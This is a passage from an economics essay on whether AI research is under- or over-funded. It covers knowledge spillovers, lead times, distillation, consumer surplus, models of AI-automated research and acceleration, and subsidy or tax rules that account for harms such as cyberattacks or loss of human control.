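| More science and engineering students | Medium | Long run | Reduces it |
| More trade and competition | High | Medium run | Increases it |
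| Patent reform | Medium | Medium run | Unknown |

Bloom, Van Reenen and Williams recommend tax credits and direct public funding for quick results, and a larger supply of scientists for the long run. Skilled immigration helps in both the short and the long run. Trade and competition probably have a smaller effect on innovation but cost the government little. They reach no conclusion about patent reform, but Moscona's study of crops strengthens the case for patents in at least one industry.

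The ranking is sensible, but tax credits and immigration may rank high partly because they are easier to study. A tax limit or a visa rule creates two groups that economists can compare, whereas the benefits of basic research spread over many years and industries. Fieldhouse and Mertens's later estimates of the return on government research suggest that public funding deserves at least as much weight as tax credits.

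Taxes pay for all the subsidies, and they discourage some work and investment. Suppose this costs the economy an additional 30 cents for each dollar of revenue. If a dollar of tax relief leads to $2.30 of additional research, as the British calculation suggests, research is worth subsidising when each dollar of it brings society at least $1.13. If the relief leads to only 50 cents of research, the threshold is $1.60. Most estimates of the social return are above both figures, so the cost of taxation is not a strong argument against moderate support. It matters more for very large subsidies. American industry's own research costs about 2.2 per cent of national output. A 62 per cent subsidy would raise it to 2.7 times that level if research were inversely proportional to the share of the cost that firms pay. The government's share would then be about 3.6 per cent of output every year.

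A government could spend less if it could identify the best projects and support only those. But officials often know less about a project than the firm or its investors, and they may favour companies with political connections. A tax credit for research doesn't require officials to choose projects, but it also subsidises imitations of a competitor's drug. Letting private investors choose has not worked well either. Many American states give tax credits to people who invest in young companies. Howell and four co-authors found that these credits increased such investments by about 18 per cent but did not create more high-technology firms or jobs. Much of the money went to companies with little prospect of growth or to deals that would have happened anyway.

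The US Air Force's usual competitions for small companies describe the technology it wants in detail, and winning one had no measurable effect on a company's later innovation. In 2018 the Air Force added competitions in which companies could propose anything they thought it might need. Winners of these were more likely to patent, to raise venture capital and to have the military adopt their technology. Together with Howell's results for energy companies, this suggests that a government that cannot identify the best projects should give many small first grants, let applicants propose the ideas, and be more careful with large awards to companies that have won before.

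## Who gains from AI research besides those who pay for it?

When an AI company finds a better way to train models, its competitors can learn from the discovery, and its users may gain more than they pay. Most earlier estimates of such benefits come from industries where a new product keeps its lead for years, whereas in AI competitors often catch up within months.

### Papers, weights and products

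Knowledge leaves a company most publicly through research papers. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and every competitor could use it. Keeping a method secret may make hiring harder, because researchers build their reputations on papers and employers use papers to find them. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, compared authors whose work a leading AI conference accepted with similar authors whose work it rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of six large technology firms in the next one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points.

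Some companies also publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone can then run and modify the model, and the company cannot recall the copies, though it can still keep its training data and methods private. A company that keeps the weights private can charge for every use of the model, but it gives up the outside help and extra users that openness can bring.

Competitors can learn from an AI product even when its weights are secret. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, reports that after OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several competitors followed within months, sometimes using several times less computing power for training. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little information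 was public. To prevent this kind of learning, a developer would have to limit its product to internal use or a few chosen customers, and lose sales to everyone else.

### Researchers who leave universities

Miserocchi, Noray and Wu followed the careers of 150,000 computer scientists. Between 2005 and 2020, the share of those with PhDs who worked in academia three years after graduating fell from about 61 to 47 per cent. The share at six large firms (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft) rose from 5 to 11 per cent.

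To see how this affects public knowledge, they compared researchers who moved to one of these firms with others who moved to tenure-track university posts. After five years, those at the firms were publishing 57 per cent fewer papers a year relative to the university group. Their AI papers fell by 46 per cent and their other papers by 65 per cent. By a rough calculation, this means about 1,050 fewer AI papers and 1,978 fewer other computer science papers each year.

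These totals are uncertain because the people who joined firms had been publishing at an increasing rate beforehand. The method overstates the loss if they were hurrying to impress employers, but understates it if their output would have kept accelerating had they not moved. Fewer papers also does not necessarily mean fewer discoveries, since firms may be using unpublished results privately. The researchers at firms became more likely to write highly cited AI papers, though less likely to write highly cited papers in other areas. However, *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki et al., 2025) found that researchers' work tends to become less novel and less influential after such a move. An earlier study by the same group found that citations rose only temporarily, which may explain part of the disagreement.

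Some of the knowledge appears in patents instead of papers. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the papers of 42,000 AI researchers to American employment records. Researchers who left for industry wrote 65 per cent fewer papers a year and received 530 per cent more patents than similar researchers who changed jobs within academia. The move to industry makes it easier to stop others from using the knowledge, but it doesn't hide all of it, because patents are public.

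Researchers who moved also earned 63 per cent more. By 2021 the top 1 per cent in industry earned $1.94 million a year, compared with $392,000 for the top academics (both in 2015 dollars). Firms pay some of this money to keep knowledge inside the firm.

Neither study says much about the newest developers. The six firms do not include OpenAI or Anthropic, and the career data end in 2023.

### Employees who change companies

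A company can try to keep its employees' knowledge from competitors with contracts that forbid employees to work for a competitor. American states enforce these contracts to very different degrees, and California, where many AI companies are based, bans them, so developers there have to rely more on pay to keep their staff. Epoch AI puts the salary of a junior research scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic at about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

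Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, used 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to study whether firms gain from the people they hire. They identified AI workers by looking for AI skills in job titles and descriptions, and traced moves from 15,964 American companies to 2,189 listed ones. For each listed company, they calculated the average share of AI workers at the companies it had hired from, weighted by how many people each had supplied.

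Companies with the same labour, capital and materials had about 0.005 per cent more sales when this share was 1 per cent higher. If the share doubled, sales would be about 0.35 per cent higher, or $3.5 million for a company with $1 billion in annual sales. Similar studies of ordinary information technology find effects four to six times as large. Wang and colleagues call AI spillovers two to three times larger, but only after allowing for AI workers being about a tenth as common.

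Well-run companies may simply find it easier to hire from AI-intensive ones. This is a serious concern because Wang and colleagues compared companies within an industry rather than each company with itself over time. To address it, they also used differences in how strictly the states of workers' previous employers enforced noncompete agreements. The estimated effect remained positive but was so much larger that they drew conclusions only from its direction.

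They also found that companies gained mainly when they hired from "flat" organisations or from ones that experimented a lot. They measured flatness by dividing the number of employees by the number of management levels, and distinguished at most 12 levels. A company with 120,000 employees and 12 levels scores 10,000, while a start-up with 60 employees and four levels scores 15. The result may therefore partly mean that people from large companies bring more useful knowledge.

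### Using AI is different from inventing it

Most companies in the hiring study use AI rather than develop frontier models. If a retailer hires an engineer who learned to forecast demand at a bank, the retailer gains from the bank's experience using AI. The study is therefore weak evidence of how much Google learns from OpenAI's research.

In *Innovation without Borders?*, Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026) report an experiment that deals only with AI adoption. They surveyed 3,300 firms in 12 EU countries and gave a random half of them correct figures on how many similar firms had invested in AI. Most had guessed too low. When a firm came to expect that 1 percentage point more of its domestic peers would invest, its own expected investment rate rose by 0.57 points. Expectations about foreign peers had no detectable effect. Firms may copy domestic peers because they fear losing customers,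 so the domestic effect is not necessarily a knowledge spillover.

*The network advantage* (Barabuffi, Cricchio and colleagues, 2026), a study of Chinese patents, is closer to research. It used 176,441 AI papers to measure how closely 26 Chinese regions worked together between 2006 and 2020. When a region's co-authoring partners produced 10 per cent more AI patents, its own rose by about 0.5 per cent. Regions that are already strong in AI may choose each other as partners, so Barabuffi and colleagues predicted the links partly from where China had founded leading universities before 1966.

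The data cover so few regions that the effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 1 per cent. The gains went almost entirely to regions where private Chinese firms dominated high-technology research, and Barabuffi and colleagues conclude that collaboration widens regional gaps. But in their data, regions and years with a larger private share tended to have fewer AI patents per person, so it is not clear that the regions already ahead gain most.

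### Learning from a competitor's answers

Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. Developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but a competitor can also buy access to a model at the ordinary price, train on its answers, and gain part of its ability. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models.

Distilling a model does not take much text. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens (short pieces of text) are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. How well the distilled model performs depends on its size. R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, answered 71.5 per cent of a set of difficult science questions correctly. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters got 62.1 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion got 33.8 per cent.

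Epoch AI asked whether such methods can make up for having a tenth of the computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Companies with less computing power can look for better methods themselves, copy other companies' methods, or distil their models. Richer companies can also copy from poorer ones and look for new methods, with more computing power for experiments. Only distillation clearly favours the company that is behind. Epoch AI guesses, from patchy evidence, that distillation reduces the computing power needed severalfold, but not tenfold.

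Copying also costs money. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs. This fits Cohen and Levinthal's argument that a firm has to do its own research before it can use what others know.

### How long does a lead last?

Models with published weights give a rough idea of how quickly others catch up with the leading developers, because most developers of these models have less computing power than the leaders. For each day from January to May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the last date when the leading closed model was no better, within the margin of error. The open models lagged by four months on average, compared with three from 2023 to October 2025. The lag was six months if the open model had to score higher outright.

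Other comparisons give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the lag in cyber security at six to seven months in October 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten. Its American counterpart, CAISI, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier in the spring of 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so the private tests are probably more reliable. All these figures leave out models that the leading companies have not released.

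A lead of four to ten months is much shorter than the ten years that Jones and Williams assumed for an average design. But losing that lead does not end a developer's profits as abruptly as a better product does in Aghion and Howitt's model, because customers may stay with an AI model they know.

### Why give a model away?

Some companies publish their models' weights even though competitors learn so quickly. By August 2026 people had published more than 150,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) cite this figure in the latest version of *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* and use an economic model to explain when openness pays.

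In the model, a developer sells a company access to its AI model, which the company uses to build an application such as a coding assistant. The developer sets a fee and decides how much to disclose. More disclosure makes the AI model easier to adapt, so the company uses it more and learns how it behaves. This experience makes it cheaper to stay with the same developer. But when a competitor appears in the second period, the published tools and information also make the competitor's AI model easier to adopt.

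The best choice depends on how much the application company learns from experience:

- If it learns little, the developer discloses everything, charges a high fee and accepts that it will lose the customer.
- If it learns more, the developer still charges a high fee but discloses less, to make leaving harder.
- If it learns a great deal, the developer lowers the fee and discloses more again, because the customer's experience is now enough to keep it.

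A law that requires full disclosure can therefore backfire. A developer in the last position can no longer keep its customer, so it has no reason to charge a low fee. The higher fee can reduce use of the model by more than the extra openness increases it. This problem can disappear if the customer's experience is also useful with other models.

In this model, usage improves the customer's skill but not the developer's next model. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) adds the effect of developers learning from the people who adapt their models. Using data from Hugging Face, the paper estimates that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half its cost, and it attributes the rest to better models later. The paper infers this later benefit, rather than observing it directly, by assuming that companies choose the openness that is best for them. But a company may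 also have political or personal reasons for publishing a model. Still, if developers learn from outsiders even part of the time, publishing weights brings some benefit to them as well as to their competitors.

### What users gain beyond the price

In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked representative samples of American adults whether they would give up AI tools such as ChatGPT for a month in return for various sums of money. Someone who gives up a tool also stops paying for it, so the sum they demand measures what they gain beyond the price.

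| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average user's gain per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median user's gain per month | $3.40 | $11.40 |
| Adult users | 98 million | 115 million |
| Total gain per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The average is much higher than the median because a minority of users value AI very highly. If everyone valued it only as much as the median user does, the total for 2026 would be about $16 billion. In figures Collis presented at Ivey Business School, 12 per cent of users would not give up AI for $400 a month. These users account for at least $49 of the $98 average, so the total depends heavily on answers that are hard to check.

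In a newspaper article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated that users gained $97 billion from AI in 2024 and that the main developers' American revenue was about $7 billion. On these figures, users received 93 per cent of the combined total. Their real share was higher, because developers had to pay for computing and staff out of their revenue. Jones and Williams, by contrast, had assumed that the owners of a design receive around 40 per cent of what it directly contributes.

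The comparison supports the idea that AI developers collect an unusually small share of the value they create. But survey respondents were comparing today's AI with no AI at all. A developer's next project would only improve on what already exists, and the surveys do not show what that improvement is worth.

### Too little AI research, or too much?

The four distortions in Jones and Williams's model all apply to frontier developers, but economists have measured them very unevenly.

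| Distortion | Effect on research | What has evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncaptured buyer surplus | Too little | Users' total gain from AI tools | Their gain from the next improvement |
| Knowledge spillovers | Too little | Lags, hiring and joint papers | The value of one developer's research to the others |
| Duplication | Too much | The share of computing power that goes to experiments | How many experiments repeat a competitor's |
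| Business stealing | Too much | Little beyond the fact that developers compete for the same customers | How much of a new model's profit comes from competitors |

Short leads can be a sign of either problem. In the earlier business-stealing example, an innovator with a 20 per cent better product earned $120 million a year until someone overtook it, and society gained $20 million a year permanently. If the average lead is six months instead of ten years, the innovator's profits are worth only about $59 million. Society's gain is still worth $400 million if nobody else would have found the improvement. The innovator would then turn down a project that cost $100 million, although society would gain $300 million from it after costs.

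If a competitor would have made the same improvement six months later anyway, society gains only half a year's benefit, or about $10 million. The innovator would still spend up to $59 million to get there first. Racing can waste money in this way, even before counting any risks to others. The measured lags cannot distinguish between the two cases, because they show when competitors caught up but not whether they could have done so on their own.

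Duplicated research could be expensive. In *How open model ecosystems compound*, Lambert (2026) reports estimates that about 80 per cent of the computing power behind a leading model goes to research rather than to the final training run. If five companies each spent $80 million on the same experiments and $20 million on a final run, they would spend $500 million in total. If one company ran the experiments and shared the results, the total would be $180 million. Lambert argues that Chinese developers already avoid some of this duplication by publishing detailed reports. However, real companies do not all run the same experiments, and they would have less reason to run any if they had to share everything.

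Private spending on AI is very large. Capital spending by the biggest cloud companies has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), so leaks of knowledge have not stopped companies from investing. One reason may be that a company with its own data centres and customers can profit from an idea even when others know it too. But much of the spending goes on data centres that serve customers rather than on research. And since companies spend for their own profit, the amount alone doesn't show whether society would want more or less.

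If there is a shortage, it is more likely to be in research that many developers could use than in training runs that put one company a few months ahead. Companies have a strong incentive to pay for those runs, and the movement of researchers into industry has probably reduced the amount of published research.

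## What changes when AI does the research?

In the growth models described so far, people do the research, and the number of researchers grows slowly. AI could change this, because a better AI system can do more of the work of developing the next one. Research effort would then depend on earlier discoveries rather than on the size of the population.

### When ideas produce researchers

In the knowledge production function, dA/dt = δ R^λ A^φ, λ allows for duplication and φ for the effect of existing ideas on new ones. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of computer chips. If a discovery halves the computing that an AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many of them, so research effort, R, is proportional to the stock of ideas, A. Replacing R with kA, where k is a constant, gives

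dA/dt = δ k^λ A^(λ+φ).

The growth rate is this divided by A, so it is proportional to A^(λ+φ−1). It rises as ideas accumulate if λ + φ is above 1. For any φ below 1, this is the same as

λ / (1 − φ) > 1.

For the whole American economy, 1−φ is about 3.1 when λ is 1, so the ratio is about 0.32. Each doubling of A would cut its growth rate by more than three quarters. Progress would keep slowing even with AI doing all the research, because new ideas get harder to find faster than the number of AI researchers grows. This calculation leaves out extra output that could pay for more chips.

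The ratio seems to be higher for AI software. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates of the ratio for three fields of AI research, which have central values between 1.2 and 1.9. (In an intelligence explosion, years of AI progress happen in months or less.) On average, λ is 1.40 and 1−φ is 1.01, so each doubling of software efficiency would raise its growth rate by 31 per cent.

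Efficiency now doubles about every 4.5 months. If AI did all the research, each doubling would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. After a year and a half, progress would be ten times as fast as today. If this pattern continued indefinitely, efficiency would become infinite after about 19 months, so the equation has to fail before then.

There are good reasons to doubt these numbers. For two of the three fields, the range of uncertainty includes values well below 1. A λ of 1.40 would also mean that twice as many researchers find 2.6 times as many ideas, whereas duplication should keep the increase below double. Computing power was growing quickly too, and the estimates probably attribute some of its effect to researchers. With the same ratio, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months if λ is 1 and about 44 months if λ is 0.5. If the ratio itself is too high, progress may not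 accelerate at all. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, so the ratio could also be too low.

AI researchers also need computing power for their experiments. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Smaller experiments may be enough, but nobody has settled this.

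The ratios for software and for the whole economy measure different things. Software that runs on half as many chips doubles A for an AI developer, but it adds very little to the output of a farm or a hospital.

### Automating research one task at a time

AI does not yet do all the research. In a 2017 paper, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones described partial automation by dividing work into tasks, with machines taking over more and more of them and people doing the rest. Jones and Tonetti summarise the result in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). The tasks left to people can hold growth back, but growth could become explosive if AI took over every task in both production and research.

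The effect of partial automation depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential. Economists call a task that others cannot replace a weak link, because it limits total output however good the others become. If AI does a share s of the work infinitely well and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

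(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

How much AI increases research output depends heavily on whether researchers can switch to the work it can't do. Suppose that research consists of 20 equally costly tasks and AI does 19 of them instantly and for free. With σ at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use for the economy, research output becomes only 3.6 times as large if nobody switches tasks. If the researchers who did those 19 tasks all move to the last one and are equally good at it, output becomes 72 times as large.

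Automation can also raise research effort steadily. Suppose machines are plentiful and take over 2 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. The same number of people then concentrate on fewer tasks, and research effort grows by 2/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.9 per cent a year. With 1−φ at 3.1 and λ at 1, this would keep TFP growing by about 0.9 per cent a year without population growth. For growth to accelerate, automation has to speed up or eventually reach the last task.

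### Feedback between research sectors

Better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips let software researchers run more experiments. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026) worked out when research sectors that help each other in this way make growth accelerate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains the condition using a matrix, a square table of numbers. The matrix shows by what percentage the additions to each stock, such as software or chip technology, rise when another stock is 1 per cent larger. Growth accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, a single number that measures the combined strength of all the feedback, is above 1.

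For example, suppose that 1 per cent more knowledge in either software or hardware raises the output of new ideas by 0.6 per cent in the same field and by 0.5 per cent in the other. Progress in either field would slow down if the other stood still. But when both fields have 1 per cent more knowledge, each produces 1.1 per cent more new ideas, which corresponds to an eigenvalue of 1.1, so growth accelerates.

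The same method can include feedback through the economy. AI raises output or a developer's revenue, and the gains pay for more chips and data, which improve AI. This feedback makes acceleration easier, although building chip factories and data centres takes years.

Davidson and his co-authors find that growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. But testing whether this condition holds requires data that hardly exist. Chan and colleagues point out that we do not know which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would hold back progress.

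### Has progress become self-sustaining?

Cunningham and colleagues test a simpler condition with data from AI companies. They call acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without more people or more chips. This requires

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of software efficiency on capability > 1.

The return to research is the ratio λ/(1−φ). Dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs gives an estimate of this return. Software efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year, so the estimate is about 1.

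They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. A 1 per cent rise in software efficiency adds about 0.065 points, which makes the last factor 6.5. For the product to exceed 1, each additional point on the index has to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

The actual figure seems to be lower. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is 9 per cent per point when spread over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is too high, partly because engineers' work is only one input into research.

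The conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9 and 15 per cent suggests. The paper also cites an estimate that software efficiency improves tenfold a year, which would double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent. But if AI has only doubled productivity, the top of the range in a survey of technical workers, the actual figure falls to about 4 per cent. So progress was probably not self-sustaining over the whole period, but the data don't rule it out for the newest models.

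AI's role in research is growing fast. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80 per cent of approved code at Anthropic by May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

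These figures measure work rather than discoveries, and a company can write eight times as much code without learning eight times as much. There is also some evidence on judgement. Anthropic compared its Claude Mythos Preview model with human researchers on decisions about what to do next in a project, and the model did better 64 per cent of the time. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

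Acceleration could also be brief if AI improves only part of the process. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each use 50 units of computing. If AI cuts one step to a tenth of its computing use, the total falls from 100 to 55 units, but eliminating that step would save only another five. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", and think that AI may advance rapidly in work that is easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, before it does so in the rest of the economy.

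### The length of each cycle

The equations above treat progress as continuous, but a developer has to finish and train a new model before using it for research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that the length of this cycle determines whether capability could become infinite in a finite time, as the equation for AI software predicts.

If every cycle takes at least three months, a developer can complete at most eight in two years. Capability is then still finite, no matter how much each cycle adds. It could become infinite by a certain date only if infinitely many cycles finished before then, which requires the cycles to shrink towards zero quickly enough. Cycles of two years, one year, six months and so on add up to four years. But if they last 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year and so on, their sum grows without limit, so capability is still finite at any given date.

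Growth can still accelerate when the cycles have a minimum length, if the gain in each cycle rises more than in proportion to capability. Ord finds another path plausible, in which growth speeds up while AI shortens the cycles, settles at a faster constant rate, then slows as the possible improvements run out.

The argument is mathematical and uses no data. However, major training runs can take three months or more, so a minimum length is realistic. Developers can avoid some of the delay by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but it is unclear how much.

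### Weak links in the whole economy

Even very fast progress in AI may raise incomes slowly. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. Computers do calculations almost instantly, but people still have to decide which calculations to do.

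Jones and Tonetti turn this argument into a simulation. In their model, new ideas improve machines much faster than they improve workers, so firms gradually give more tasks to machines. This raises output, part of which pays for more research. The table shows two versions. In one, machines keep improving as they have in American private business since 1950. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry.

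| | Like private business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines improve faster than workers by | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth of income per person at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Growth later on | 2.5% in 2075 | Almost 10% in 2040 |
| Strength of the feedback, Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| In the end | Growth of 19% a year | Infinite income before 2060 |

The last row assumes that machines can eventually do any task, but that people always do some share of the work, which keeps shrinking. If people instead have to do 3 per cent of tasks for ever, growth eventually falls to 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which workers improve. In the version based on private business, nobody could tell these two futures apart for about 75 years. Income in 2060 is only 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed constant.

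Growth explodes if Φ is above 1, where

Φ = [λ / (1 − φ)] × [θ_L + θ_K s_K / (1 − s_K)].

Here θ_L and θ_K are the percentages by which 1 per cent more ideas improve workers and machines, and s_K is the share of income that goes to the owners of machines, about 0.36 in the long run. With λ at 1 and φ at −2, the first part is a third, almost the same as the economy-wide 0.32. The second part is about 2.9 in the version based on private business, because ideas improve machines more than proportionally and the extra output buys more machines. The product is 0.95, just below the threshold of 1 at which growth would explode. If 1−φ were 2.5, which is within the range of published estimates, the product would be 1.14. The model is therefore much better evidence that growth would accelerate slowly than that it would never explode.

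Jones and Tonetti's data on past automation are also unusual. They had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over, which they call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation in private business was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between how fast machines and workers improve would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1, and past automation would be a poor guide to what AI can do.

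The blog post *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) responds to an earlier version of the simulation, in which output was only about 4 per cent higher by 2040, and gives reasons to expect faster growth. In the model, each new idea improves machines at all tasks by the same percentage, whereas real companies would aim their research at the tasks holding them back. The model also has no separate stock of AI ideas, so it cannot include AI that improves itself. AI might raise φ by helping scientists combine earlier work, and λ by helping them avoid unpromising directions. Where AI works as a digital employee, companies can add more such employees by buying chips.

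The version based on the computer industry answers part of this, since it assumes much faster automation than before and a large rise in income still takes decades. The point about directing research at weak links is harder to answer, because automating a task becomes more valuable as that task becomes the main limit on output. But this helps only with tasks that research can automate, and a clinical trial still has to run until its patients respond.

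### Adjusting for underinvestment

*GATE* (2025), a model by Epoch AI, can simulate what happens if companies do too little AI research. In the model, an imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, chips, hardware and software research, and other investment. AI then automates more tasks as computing power and software improve.

A planner who counts every benefit would never underinvest, so the model has an optional adjustment, ξ (xi), for the gap between social and private returns to research. It makes the planner "myopic", meaning that the planner undervalues research and does less of it, although everyone still benefits from whatever research takes place. For example, a user who thinks developers count only a third of the benefits can make the planner ignore the other two thirds. The opposite setting represents companies that do too much research.

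The user chooses the size of the gap, so the model can show how long underinvestment would delay automation but not whether underinvestment exists. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen's ratio of social to private return, 2.7, could serve as a starting point, but it comes from data on ordinary companies before 2001. The model has only one planner, so it can't show developers racing each other. It also omits what AI might do for research in other fields, which could be a large part of the benefit.

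### Combining ideas that are too similar

Companies may also choose the wrong kind of research. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that innovate by combining existing ideas. Combining ideas from distant fields, as when physicists applied their methods to financial markets, is more likely to fail but adds more to knowledge when it works. It also opens up a new area for other researchers.

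These openings benefit society but threaten the innovating firm, because competitors can use them to replace its product sooner. The firm therefore treats part of its own knowledge spillover as a drawback and chooses ideas that are closer together.

In this model, AI makes distant combinations relatively easier, but it also helps competitors and attracts more firms into research, so each innovation earns money for a shorter time. In the main simulation, firms choose more distant ideas until AI does about 80 per cent of research tasks, and then closer ones again. With larger spillovers and less crowding between firms, the turning point comes at about 25 per cent. In that case, automating more than about 70 per cent of tasks slows the growth of knowledge.

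Bazzichi and colleagues show that society would gain if firms tried somewhat more distant combinations whenever an innovation raises the stock of knowledge by less than 172 per cent. Hardly any innovation adds that much, so firms in the model are nearly always too cautious, with or without AI. This result assumes a fixed number of research firms, and the simulations use illustrative values rather than estimates.

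Evidence from real research is mixed. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study of scientific papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.6 per cent. But after AlphaFold 2 came out, biologists did more research on proteins whose shapes had been unknown.

A general research subsidy could make this problem worse. In the model, cheaper research attracts more firms, which shortens the life of each innovation and makes ambitious projects less worthwhile. This is an inference from the model's equations, since Bazzichi and colleagues do not study subsidies. They suggest that longer protection for innovators would encourage bolder research, though it would also keep prices high for longer.

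### Does a developer keep more of the benefit?

In Romer's model, an inventor earns nothing when later researchers build on a design. A developer that uses its own AI models for research makes some of those later discoveries itself, and therefore keeps more of the benefit. None of these studies measures how much more, so the answer has to be inferred.

Suppose five equally large developers each do the same amount of research. One of them finds an improvement that would save any of them $100 million a year in research costs for two years, after which it goes out of date.

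| When the other four learn of it | The developer's saving | Everyone's saving | The developer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | $200 million | $1,000 million | 20% |
| After six months | $200 million | $800 million | 25% |
| Never | $200 million | $200 million | 100% |

The developer saves the same amount in every case. Its share rises only because the others save less, so a developer that keeps most of the benefit may just be good at keeping secrets. Competitors tend to catch up within months, so the middle row is the most realistic.

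A developer that uses its own models has more reason to do research. If the improvement costs $150 million to find, the developer will pay for it even without selling anything, because its own use is worth $200 million. If it costs $300 million, the developer would need another $100 million from customers or from business taken from competitors, even though the improvement would be worth $800 million to the five developers together.

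Faster research probably also makes secrecy more attractive, because a developer can accomplish more during a lead of a few months. Chan and colleagues note that companies use their newest systems internally first, and that much of research could be automated without outsiders knowing. The gap between private and social returns may therefore shrink, because developers gain more from their own discoveries and everyone else gains less.

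## Should AI research be subsidised, taxed or steered?

The usual argument for subsidising research is that other people benefit from it. AI research may also expose them to harm, such as cyberattacks or the loss of human control over powerful systems. Policy should therefore depend on the net effect on everyone except the developer. If others gain more than they lose, the developer will do too little research and a subsidy can help, but if the harm to them is greater, the developer will do too much and a tax makes more sense.

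### Subtracting the harm

We can illustrate the rule with estimates by Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, who put the private return on research at 20.7 per cent and the social return at 55.0 per cent. Each dollar of research therefore brings others a net gain of 34.3 cents a year. The estimates are for listed American firms up to 2001, not for AI. To allow for harm, we subtract it from the social return before using the formula for the corrective subsidy.

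| Expected yearly harm to others, per dollar of research | Social return after harm | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | Subsidy of 62% |
| 20 cents | 35.0% | Subsidy of 41% |
| 34.3 cents | 20.7% | Neither |
| 45 cents | 10.0% | Tax of 107% |
| 60 cents | −5.0% | Stop the research |

The harm could be a small chance of a large loss. On a $100 million project, 34.3 cents per dollar is $34.3 million a year, which is the expected cost of an accident with a 1 per cent annual chance of costing others $3.43 billion.

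If courts made developers pay for all the harm they cause, a tax would be unnecessary. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, so it has little reason to prevent losses beyond that. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) suggests requiring the main AI developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally with a specialised insurer they own jointly. They would then pay for some of the risk in advance.

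The harm may also arrive before most of the benefits. Jones argues that weak links, which delay the gains from AI, may speed up the risks, because someone who uses AI to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory has to damage only one link.

### The right amount of the wrong research

A single rate for all AI research would work badly if some projects are much more dangerous than others. Suppose half of the spending goes to harmless projects and half to projects with an expected harm of 60 cents per dollar. The average expected harm is 30 cents per dollar, for which the formula gives a subsidy of 17 per cent. This would expand both kinds of research. With separate rates, the harmless projects would get a subsidy of 62 per cent and the dangerous ones would stop.

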